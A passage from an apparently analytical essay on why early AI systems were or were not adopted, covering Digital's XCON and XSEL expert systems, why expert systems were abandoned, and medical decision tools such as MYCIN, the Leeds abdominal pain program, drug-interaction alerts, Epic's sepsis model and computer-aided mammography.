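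Digital still had organisational problems. Several groups inside the company competed for the same few specialists, and nobody had the authority to choose among projects. One team had funding for two years, after which it was supposed to support itself with fees from other departments. This pushed it towards quick jobs and away from work that many later systems could have shared. Digital eventually set up a central AI Technology Center with its own training programme and a committee to make the major decisions.

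By 1989, 59 technical staff maintained the rules and infrastructure of Digital's internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. The magazine took the number from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), the company team's own account of its first ten years. The number covers XCON and related systems, so it isn't directly comparable with the 12 people of 1980, but it shows that the work did not decline as the technology matured.

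### XSEL and the sales staff

XSEL was the sales counterpart of XCON. A salesperson described what a customer needed, and XSEL chose the processor, memory, software and devices. It then passed this partial order to XCON, which added the cabinets and cables and configured the complete system. In principle, the point of sale was a better place to catch errors than the factory, because the customer could still answer questions.

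As with R1, the university designed XSEL and delivered it to Digital, which again had to train people to maintain it. The staff who looked after XCON had no time for a second system. Experience with the first expert system therefore saved Digital less on the second than one might expect. Polit says XSEL made the company see the need for a formal training programme.

XSEL also depended on many more people than R1 did. A plant's management could assign one editor to check R1's output, and the technicians would keep receiving diagrams much as before. XSEL was a sales tool, so it was useful only if each salesperson chose to use it.

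*Managerial Influence in the Implementation of New Technology* (Leonard-Barton and Deschamps, 1988) studied salespeople who had been given an expert system. The system was almost certainly Digital's XSEL, since Leonard-Barton had published a case study of an expert system at Digital the year before. Salespeople felt that their managers had encouraged them to adopt it if they rated low on openness to this sort of innovation, the importance they gave the task, skill at the task, or sales. Those who rated high on any of these measures felt no influence from management. Although everyone had much the same access to the system, the stronger salespeople tended to find it more accessible.

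Leonard-Barton and Deschamps suggest that adoption inside a company may happen in two steps. Some people take up a new tool as soon as they can get it, and the rest wait until a manager tells them to. The evidence is what users remembered of their managers' influence, which could differ from what the managers did. The best salespeople may have heard the same encouragement and ignored it. In either case, supplying the software was enough for only some of the staff.

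Digital's early users were a poor basis for forecasting how quickly others would adopt the system, because they were disproportionately good at their jobs and interested in the technology. They may also have been a poor basis for estimating its benefits. A tool that picks components presumably helps most the salespeople who are worst at picking them, and those salespeople waited to use it.

Leonard-Barton (1991), in *The role of process innovation and adaptation in attaining strategic technological capability*, later made the more general point that the greater the benefits a company wants from a new technical system, the more organisational change it should expect. Digital's experience fits this. It had to change one job to check diagrams in one plant, but to get correct orders from the sales force it had to change how every salesperson worked.

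### Building against integration

Integration cost is what it takes to connect a working system to an organisation's data, software, staff and procedures, and to keep it working. The table below shows Digital's recorded effort on one scale.

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Writing the prototype | About 3 |
| All development up to validation, prototype included | Under 12 |
| Collecting the component data | About 3 |
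| Rewriting R1 in the newer version of OPS | About 4 |
| Teaching OPS to five rule-writers | About 15 |
| The 12-person support group, per year | 144 |
| All 59 technical staff on expert systems in 1989, per year | 708 |

The rows overlap because the rule-writers learned OPS while they were in the support group, and McDermott's total may already include the component data. On a simple reading, the support group used twelve times as much labour each year as building R1 had taken.

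That overstates the case, because the group also extended R1 to new computers, which is building. A stricter count leaves out all five rule-writers and keeps only the seven people who managed the group, collected data, or worked on access and procedures. In less than two months, those seven would still put in as much work as R1's original development took. The development figure is a little too low, because R1 used an existing rule language and the figure probably leaves out some of the time that Digital's specialists spent on criticism. But even if the true figure was three times as high, the seven would have passed it within six months.

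Digital thought this was worth paying for, and it was probably right. Two estimates of the savings are in common use. Middlesex University gives $25 million a year for XCON alone, alongside its statistics for 1986, but does not say who made the estimate. Digital's own figure was over $40 million a year, but Communications of the ACM notes that it covered XCON and a related system together, so both figures could be right. Neither comes with an explanation of what was counted or whether the cost of the staff was subtracted.

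Digital also had a reason to be generous, since it sold computers to AI researchers and, according to Polit, XCON had given it the image of a leading AI practitioner.

If each of the 59 staff cost $150,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the total would be about $9 million, well below even the lower estimate of the savings. The cost per person is a guess, but at twice that figure the total would be about $18 million and Digital would still save money overall, so XCON deserves its reputation as a success.

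Most companies could not have repeated Digital's success. The savings grow with the number of orders, but the cost of maintaining the rules grows with the number of components and how often they change, and is much the same at any order volume. A manufacturer with a product range as complicated as Digital's but a twentieth of its orders might have saved $1–2 million a year, while a support group of 12 would have cost it $1.8 million at $150,000 per person.

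## Why were most early expert systems abandoned?

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced by telephone an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992, most of these systems had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive. That is roughly the share that would survive if each system had a one-in-five chance of dropping out each year.

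Gill's analysis suggested that the most important causes of abandonment were managerial, and that the programs had generally met their technical and economic targets. Users did not accept the systems, companies could not keep the people who had built them, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, and the organisation's priorities changed.

The survival rate of a third may be too high, because a company that had lost everyone who worked on its system was presumably harder to trace by telephone than one that still ran it. It may also be too low for expert systems in general, because these were first attempts and later systems may have lasted longer. Companies drop ordinary business software too, so it would help to compare the rate with the share of such software of the same age that was still running in 1992.

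Some systems also went out of use for reasons that had little to do with expert systems. Bobrow and colleagues describe Darn, a prototype at Xerox that helped technicians repair a disk unit. The project looked well chosen because repairs to this unit were taking up 30–50% of the repair group's resources. But after three months' work and a three-month interruption, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board, which left almost nothing to diagnose. At Nokia, the DXCON program configured several hundred telephone exchange deliveries before the company retired it around 1997 because the fixed-line exchange business had shrunk.

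### The case that managers were to blame

Gill's list of causes includes user acceptance, and *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) offers further evidence for it. The study examined how systems from the early and mid-1980s had changed their users' work. Research on job design had found that people are more motivated when they have control over a task and when it is less routine. Gill found that changes in this direction were significantly associated with people still using a system years later. A system could therefore lose its users by making their work duller, even if it improved their decisions.

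Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems they had helped build at Nokia from 1986 onwards. One was a project planner that could schedule tasks automatically to finish a project as early as possible. Its users mostly moved the tasks around by hand because this gave them more flexibility. Another, RFT, was meant to design radio circuits using rules collected from experienced engineers. The prototype was fairly easy to build, but the rules proved too difficult to keep up to date and were dropped. Engineers were still using RFT's graphical interface with a separate circuit simulator more than ten years later. Nurminen and colleagues concluded that users value automation only up to a point and want to understand a solution before they accept it. Because the researchers chose systems that lasted, their evidence shows more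 about what those systems had in common than about why others were abandoned.

The handover to maintenance was already a known problem in 1986. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that some projects ended abruptly once the excitement of the prototype faded and someone worked out what the system would cost to develop and maintain. Even Digital almost cancelled R1 three times because of its early mistakes. Losing developers was a particular danger in those years because, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages.

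By contrast, a study of 130 expert systems at Du Pont by Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson found that support from managers made no detectable difference, according to Nurminen and colleagues' summary. It found that success depended on the importance of the problem and the quality of the developers and their software tools. However, most of these systems were very small and had a single developer, and a chemist who builds a program for a few colleagues needs little from management. A smaller study by Duchessi and O'Keefe, which compared three successes with three failures in three companies, found that management support did matter. Managers probably matter most when a system has to stay in use after its developer leaves.

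### The case that the technology was to blame

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a more technical history. Expert systems were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, lacked common sense, handled incomplete or uncertain information badly and could not learn, although the world they described kept changing. They were expensive to develop and maintain. Many also covered only a small part of a professional's job, so even a good one saved little. Senator accepts that AI projects, like other software projects, also fail for non-technical reasons.

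He describes three ways a technology boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding disappears. In realism, enthusiasm falls slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In an "explosion", the technology meets expectations and transforms the world. He places expert systems in the first group, although their rules survived as a component of other software. His argument is broad and retrospective, and unlike Gill's study, it does not examine why individual systems were abandoned.

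But the systems did have technical problems. Bobrow and colleagues explain that the rules in most practical systems often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a memoir by an analyst who had followed the vendors, a reader says that rule-based programs for diagnosing computer network faults in the mid-1990s gave "completely absurd answers" to problems slightly beyond their knowledge.

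The commenter, who had also helped move XCON from research into use at Digital, recalls that the program would go into an endless loop when McDermott added new rules. Someone would spend hours finding the cause with poor debugging tools, and then another loop would appear. This is one person's memory, but it fits Hillyer's warning about adding rules.

The people who sold expert systems also put much of the blame on the difficulty of acquiring knowledge and keeping it current. At the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, Feigenbaum recalled asking the president of Fujitsu Laboratories in 1987 what message he should take back to the United States, and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Paul Harmon, the newsletter editor, added that human experts keep learning by reading and going to conferences, whereas a knowledge base handed from one company to another would be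 out of date within a year or two. Feigenbaum put the cost of maintaining Digital's configuration system at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars.

### How the two explanations fit together

The managerial and technical explanations often describe the same events. Suppose the pump program from the first section saves a factory $100,000 a year and takes half of one knowledge engineer's time, which costs $40,000 a year. The engineer leaves for a better-paid job. The factory keeps buying new equipment, and each year the program's rules stop applying to 15% of the repairs they still covered. After three years the program is right about 61% of repairs, and the mechanics can't tell from the screen which ones. Checking every diagnosis takes them about as long as making it themselves, so they stop using the program. The manager could hire and train a replacement engineer, but has other uses for the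 money.

A researcher who telephoned this factory would hear about all four of Gill's causes. The program had also met its technical and economic objectives, since the company had set them when the rules were up to date. But the engineer's departure would have mattered much less if the program had learned from the mechanics' corrections. Gill's finding that systems met their objectives therefore does not rule out a technical cause that took effect later.

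Neither explanation is enough by itself. If technical limits had made failure inevitable, a third of the systems Gill studied would not have thrived, and Digital would not have used XCON through most of the 1980s. Digital could keep using XCON because it paid people to do what the program could not.

Nurminen and colleagues say that none of the eight Nokia systems had a stable environment, which is evidence against the idea that the surviving systems lasted because their subjects were stable. Most of the eight covered a wide range of work roughly and left the expert to finish the job, so the expert could handle changes that nobody had yet written into the program. A system that covered a narrow task very well was more vulnerable, because a new product could put the whole task outside its rules.

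Expert systems also fared better when somebody else was already writing the rules down. Of the eight Nokia systems, only MATIAS, which assessed farm loans for a Finnish bank, used if-then rules successfully in regular service. Most of its knowledge came from existing documents on loan policy and state subsidies. Harmon told the museum meeting that some vendors of expert system tools later found customers among banks and government agencies, which wanted software to enforce procedures from their rulebooks. He had heard that Wells Fargo had 300 people working on such rules. Published rules are also easier to keep up to date, because a knowledge engineer can read the new text of a regulation but has to notice and ask when an experienced mechanic's judgement changes.

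The most likely explanation is that expert systems could not learn, so each had a permanent running cost that managers could choose to pay or not. This would explain why so many systems were abandoned soon after their builders left. It doesn't explain the abandonment of systems that users disliked from the start, or of those, like Darn, whose purpose disappeared.

### Why relational databases spread

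Relational databases are a useful test of the managerial explanation. The same kinds of companies bought them in the same years, and those companies also had impatient managers, reluctant users and staff who left. Yet databases became standard in large firms while most early expert systems disappeared, so something about the products must have differed.

Several participants at the 2018 meeting blamed the vendors' leadership. Peter Friedland, who had worked at the expert system company IntelliCorp, thought one of the companies would have survived if it had found a chief executive as good as Larry Ellison of Oracle. Haigh replied that the database market was going to make somebody a billionaire, whether or not it was Ellison. His reply is persuasive because several database companies grew large and no general-purpose expert system company did.

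Denny Brown of Teknowledge pointed to the lack of standards. Databases shared a common query language, SQL, whereas every expert system tool had its own way of writing rules. But Brian McCune, who had sold AI systems to the military, argued that standards come after success. Another historian at the meeting searched for expert system standards and found two from 1995, which neither McCune nor Lenat had heard of. The lack of a standard was therefore probably more a result of slow adoption than a cause.

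High integration costs did not stop databases either. Friedland said that a bank that spent $1 billion on business software from a company such as SAP would spend another $3–4 billion to have it installed. The numbers were rough and offered for the sake of argument, but nobody in the room thought them absurd, and the moderator, Burton Grad, suggested an even higher ratio. Companies paid because the software ran their accounts and orders. McCune similarly said that databases replaced systems that every company already had. Expert system tools mostly offered to do something new, and a company can cancel a new project more easily than a system it already depends on, such as payroll.

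The two products also placed very different demands on their buyers. A database arrives empty, but a company fills it in the course of ordinary business, because each sale or delivery adds a record. An expert system tool also arrived empty, but to fill it the company had to find a specialist with time to spare and someone who could turn the specialist's judgement into rules. Feigenbaum summed up the vendors' mistake as "selling reasoning, not answers". According to Haigh's article, companies that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it.

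The skills were scarce even among paying customers. Lenat recalled that buyers of one expensive tool began by turning off its advanced features, because they did not understand them. Brown described a program that Teknowledge and its partners had built to detect fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships. While it was still in testing, a dealership went bankrupt at a cost of $8 million. When the team ran the program on the dealership's old accounts, it detected the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. The program was valuable, but building systems like it required people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford.

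Finally, the department that ran a company's computers was responsible for its databases but usually not for its expert systems. Feigenbaum said that his companies sold mostly to research groups and met a "giant wall" when they tried to reach the staff who ran everyday operations. At Shell, the manager of the operational computers refused to allow the programming language Lisp on them after struggling to get the last addition approved. The caution was reasonable, since the manager would be blamed for a breakdown but get little credit for a clever program. Senator gives another reason AI needed that department's cooperation. Several employees may handle one airline reservation over several days, so their work centres on a shared record, and any AI has to work closely with the database that holds it.

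Database companies could also add rules to their products more easily than expert system companies could enter the database business. In the mid-1980s, some Oracle employees attended a tutorial by Feigenbaum and told him by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the whole technique into their own product. Oracle and other database companies later added rule processing.

### Seven bottlenecks

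The early record points to seven things that could hold up an expert system, or end its use after a good start.

1. Capturing knowledge. Building a system took a great deal of a specialist's time, and Bobrow and colleagues note that the best specialists were usually the ones their employers could least spare.
2. Connecting data. Millett and Powell, whose study Nurminen and colleagues cite, found that stand-alone systems annoyed users who had to retype data the company already held. In 1987 Butler Cox still listed integration with mainstream data processing as a future development.
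3. Maintenance. Somebody had to revise the rules whenever products, procedures or regulations changed, for as long as the system was in use.
4. Checking output. A wrong answer could look just like a right one, and a large set of rules was hard to verify in advance. MATIAS had a few thousand rules and suffered from this even though most of them came from written policy.
5. User acceptance. People had to want the system, and they were less likely to want one that took away their control or the interesting part of their work.
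6. Authority and liability. Somebody had to allow the program onto the company's machines and answer for its mistakes. Gill advised companies to consider the legal implications of their systems as well as the technical ones.
7. Reorganising work. Some gains appeared only when the surrounding work changed. R1 configured computers in a more consistent style than the human editors had, for example, but Digital benefited from this only by adjusting its factory to suit.

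## Why did accurate medical decision tools take so long to matter?

Medicine is a good field for studying whether accuracy is enough to make a program useful, because doctors tested their software against specialists, sometimes blind, and researchers then recorded what hospitals did with it. Most of this software was decision support, which gives a recommendation or warning to a person who makes the decision. A few tools matched specialists in tests but were never used in patient care, while others spread to most American hospitals and did little measurable good.

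### MYCIN's test and what came after it

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) provides the best evidence of MYCIN's skill. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each chose drugs for every case from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing who had written which, or that one prescriber was a computer program.

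The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered the microbe responsible in all ten cases, as did those of three of the five specialists.

MYCIN won with a score of only 65%, partly because the raters disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN down for leaving it out. Its margin was small, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 against 50 for the best specialist, so the test is stronger evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. The test also covered only ten cases, although the team had tried MYCIN on several hundred others.

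The test used patient summaries that somebody had already written, so it left out the work of getting a patient's details into the program. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, gives this work as the main reason they never put the program on a ward. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The team considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory computers, but lacked the resources and knew that a research machine could not provide a reliable service.

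Most doctors also did not feel they needed help choosing antibiotics, although the team had good evidence that doctors often chose them badly.

The builders had their own reasons for stopping. Two of the project's specialists were leaving Stanford, funders had little interest in enlarging a program that already worked, and the computer scientists preferred to start on a better design. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, says that the team had always intended to test MYCIN on the wards but never did. They stopped updating its rules in 1978. Within five years a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and the rules were badly out of date. Yu and colleagues had credited MYCIN's good performance partly to its up-to-date knowledge.

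Workflow problems stopped MYCIN before liability could, though liability might well have stopped it eventually. Later accounts often blame legal concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a workshop report that mentions MYCIN in passing, attributes its fate to those concerns and to 30 minutes of data entry. Yu and colleagues did name legal implications as an open question, but the builders' own list of reasons does not include them.

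The same group then built ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy, and chose the task because it suited the clinic. Doctors in Stanford's cancer clinic already filled in a paper chart for each patient. ONCOCIN put the chart on a screen and worked out a treatment as the doctor filled it in, so it replaced existing paperwork. A session took 5 to 7 minutes, and doctors learned the system in half an hour. Most of its rules came from written treatment protocols, much as the rules of the Finnish bank's loan system came from policy documents. The clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981.

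In 1980, while still developing ONCOCIN, the team surveyed physicians, who rated an advice system's ability to explain its reasoning as its most important requirement. MYCIN could already do that. What people say they want from a tool only weakly predicts whether they will use it.

### Leeds: accuracy that did not travel

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, built a program in the early 1970s that used statistics where MYCIN used rules. It estimated the likely cause of sudden abdominal pain from how often each symptom had occurred with each disease in past patients. The method is Bayes's theorem, with the simplifying assumption that symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is known:

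P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × ...

In the first large test, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain with no identifiable cause. Suppose a symptom occurs in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second. Multiplying each group's share of patients by its symptom rate gives 0.196 for appendicitis and 0.098 for unexplained pain. For a patient with the symptom, appendicitis is therefore twice as likely as unexplained pain, although it was less likely before the doctor asked about the symptom.

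That test covered 304 patients who came to Leeds General Infirmary in 1971. The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The comparison slightly favoured the senior doctors, who often examined the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer.

Then a hospital in Copenhagen tried the program, and it was right only 65% of the time, according to Lilford in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on 'Big Data', Machine Learning*. Lilford, who once worked with de Dombal, blames differences in age, sex and referral patterns. If, for instance, appendicitis were half as common at the second hospital, the symptom in the example would leave the two explanations equally likely, but a program using the Leeds numbers would still rate appendicitis twice as likely. Other hospitals also understood the clinical terms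 differently, so the program needed retraining, according to Hasman's commentary on de Dombal's work.

De Dombal's group responded by using data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries, and then ran a much larger trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered eight English centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Diagnostic accuracy at the first examination rose from 45.6% before the system arrived to 65.3% with it. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and surgeons performed about half as many unnecessary operations. Deaths also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

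In four of the centres, the trial also tested different combinations of the system's parts. Some doctors got only a structured paper form that listed what to ask and examine. Others got the form and the computer, the form and regular feedback on their own results, or all three.

| What the doctors had | Accuracy at first examination |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Paper form | 56.7% |
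| Paper form and computer | 64.8% |
| Paper form, computer and feedback | 68% or higher in every hospital |

The form alone produced 11 of the 19 points gained by the form and computer together. Forty years later, in the editorial *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*, Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that the form plus feedback performed nearly as well as the full system, and conclude that disciplined data collection mattered more than the computer's advice. This weakens the case for crediting the algorithm. It also matters for adoption, because much of the benefit came from changing how junior doctors examined patients, and a hospital that installed the computer without that change would have missed that benefit.

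The trial also had staff that an ordinary hospital lacks. Doctors consulted the computer in about three-quarters of the cases where the organisers had asked them to, but a research assistant operated it in 40% of those consultations. Nearly a third of the doctors who answered a survey said the system took too long when they were busy.

In 1987 seven health districts in the north-west of England introduced the Leeds system. After twelve months only two still used it for routine care. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, interviewed chief executives, consultants and clerical staff. They attributed the drop in use to too little support from consultants, a negative attitude among junior doctors, and not enough clerical help. The shortage of clerical help was to be expected, because research assistants had done much of the typing in the trial.

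*Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) reviewed all such tools for the National Health Service, and its findings make the early successes seem less impressive. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive result in people with the disease to the odds in people without it. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed than elsewhere, and three times higher when developers ran the evaluation themselves. The only trial of effects on patients that met the review's standards, with 5,193 patients, found fewer hospital admissions but no detectable difference in burst appendixes or unnecessary operations. Doctors' use of the tools in emergency departments ranged from 10% to 77%. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on their assumptions,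 a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer.

Accuracy could also fall at hospitals that kept the program. In an editorial, Wong and colleagues describe a 15-year study at a Scottish hospital, where the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55%. At the start it beat every group of doctors, and by the end it did worse than the average junior. One explanation is that patients and medical practice changed while the program did not. Another is that the program was given harder cases. One of them, who had worked on the original project, recalls that doctors gradually stopped consulting it for obvious cases. That could lower its accuracy even if it did as well as before on each kind of case. For example, if the program gets 90% of easy cases right and 50% of hard ones, it scores 78% when 70% of its cases are easy and 55% when only one in eight is easy. We can't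 tell from the study how much of the decline each explanation accounts for.

The first version of the Leeds program was not accurate outside its home hospital. After de Dombal's group had largely fixed that, workflow held the program back, especially the problem of who would type in the data.

### Alerts in electronic records

Electronic health records removed the obstacle that had stopped MYCIN by putting the patient's drugs and test results in the same system as the advice. But hospitals were slow to buy them. Only 9.4% had even a basic system in 2008, according to the US government brief *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (ASTP, 2016). The HITECH Act of 2009 then paid hospitals to adopt these systems, and 83.8% had one by 2015.

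If the ceiling is 100%, that rise implies a steepness b of about 0.56 on the logistic curve from the first section, or about eight years to go from 10% to 90%. Cars took 12 years to replace horses. The subsidy explains much of the speed. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a comparison of 4,268 hospitals that could get the money with 851 that couldn't. Yearly adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% in the first group and from 0.1% to 3.3% in the second, which suggests that the payments, which cost about $21 billion, added about 8 percentage points a year. Adoption at psychiatric hospitals, which did not qualify, rose from 7% to only 15% between 2008 and 2015.

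These adoption figures are a poor measure of how fully hospitals used their systems, because a hospital counted as having a basic system if at least one clinical unit used each of its functions. In 2015 only 40% had a comprehensive system working in every unit.

Electronic health records came with alerts that warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that may interact. The doctor then either changes the order or overrides the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these warnings on average, with rates ranging from 55.4% to 95.7% between studies.

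A doctor may reasonably override an alert because they know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient, and "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons given. Estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to be useful. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients. Another review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, calls the effect on patients unproven.

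Most of the warnings are correct in the narrow sense that the interaction exists, but there are too many of them. If only 50 of 1,000 warnings need a doctor's attention, a doctor who dismisses them all is right 95% of the time and gets no immediate signal about the other 50. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding warnings can become a habit that carries over to the ones that matter. It also says that the subsidies spread these systems before anyone had fixed their main limitations.

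Showing fewer warnings seems to help. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from an American nursing leadership organisation, reports a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. When the software warned only about the most dangerous drug combinations, patients received 12% fewer of them. Hospitals could have done this long ago. Liability probably discourages it, since it is easier to blame a hospital or software vendor for removing a warning than for a doctor ignoring one. But the obstacle here was workflow, specifically doctors' limited attention.

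### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, whose software holds the records of a large share of American patients, also supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals that already used the software could switch the model on with little of the usual integration work, and hundreds did.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63.

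At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one. A warning is useful for sepsis patients whom doctors have not treated with antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

Later work found that much of the model's apparent accuracy came from detecting that doctors already suspected an infection, which could have inflated the developer's figures. The model's inputs included signs of that suspicion, such as orders for antibiotics. In 2024 another Michigan team reported in *NEJM AI* that the area under the curve was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they excluded scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance when they used only scores from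 before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

A model can also lose accuracy when the data change. *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022), by Halamka and Cerrato of the Mayo Clinic's technology arm, warns that this can happen in ways developers never anticipated. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes an earlier case at Michigan. The hospital switched off the Epic model in April 2020, when Covid-19 brought in so many patients with fever that the warnings became spurious.

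But sepsis warning systems have also had some success. Epic revised its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, much as de Dombal's group had done with new data after Copenhagen. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when emergency staff and a pharmacist received the original model's warnings, against 3.0 hours when they did not. A different system, developed at Johns Hopkins, monitored about 590,000 patients in five hospitals. After adjustment for severity of illness, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors confirmed the warning within three hours than when they did not. That comparison was not randomised, and doctors who respond quickly may also provide better care in other ways.

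The obstacle in 2021 was the model's poor accuracy outside the developer's data, which hospitals did not know about when they adopted it. Results were better where staff had agreed on how to respond to each warning. A mediocre model with a pharmacist ready to act on its warnings may do more good than a better one that only adds to the warnings staff already receive.

### Mammography: paid for, adopted, no more accurate

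Computer-aided detection in mammography is the clearest case of adoption without benefit. After a radiologist has read a breast X-ray, the software marks suspicious areas and the radiologist looks again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. That implies an adoption speed, b, of at least 0.57, almost exactly that of subsidised health records.

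Early evidence was encouraging. In a study of 12,860 women published in 2001, radiologists read each mammogram alone and then again with the software's marks, and they found about a fifth more cancers with the marks. But the second reading could only add to the first, so the study could not detect whether radiologists read less carefully the first time because they knew the software would check them.

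In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and about 130,000 read without it. The mammograms were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as a share of all cancers | 85.3% | 87.3% |
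| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The differences between the columns were too small to matter. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software had about half the odds of catching a cancer when they used it, which suggests the software did harm. An earlier study of 43 facilities, by Joshua Fenton and colleagues in 2007, found that facilities that installed the software performed about 20% more biopsies without a clear increase in cancers detected.

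As with drug alerts, a likely reason is that most of the marks were false alarms. If the software puts two marks on each mammogram, it makes 2,000 marks for every 1,000 women, of whom about four or five have cancer. Radiologists learn to dismiss marks, including some of the correct ones. Some radiologists may also have trusted the software when it marked nothing.

Workflow, liability and payment did not stand in the way here. Medicare paid for each use of the software whether or not it found anything, and it fitted easily into the radiologist's routine, as its advocates had promised. But it was no more accurate than radiologists already were. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at over $400 million a year. The extra fee ended in 2017, when new billing codes folded it into the ordinary payment for a mammogram.

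An economist who looked only at adoption between 2001 and 2008 would have called this one of the most successful medical technologies of the decade.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

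There were two forecasts, one about what software could do and one about jobs. The first soon looked reasonable. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. However, John Zech and colleagues (2018) found that pneumonia programs did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three out of five comparisons. The programs could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and could use that as a clue because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. Researchers in Copenhagen had found a similar drop in performance in the 1970s.

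Even so, by mid-2025 the FDA had cleared more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most handle a single task, such as finding a bleed in the brain, and most get no separate payment from insurers. One exception is a Viz.ai program that spots a likely stroke on a scan and pages the specialist. Medicare agreed in 2020 to pay hospitals up to $1,040 for each use.

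Hinton's forecast about jobs was wrong. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year, and that vacancies for radiologists were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

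That defence has some merit, because reading images is only part of a radiologist's work. But it doesn't justify the advice, because a student who followed it in 2016 would have missed one of the best-paid medical careers of the following decade.

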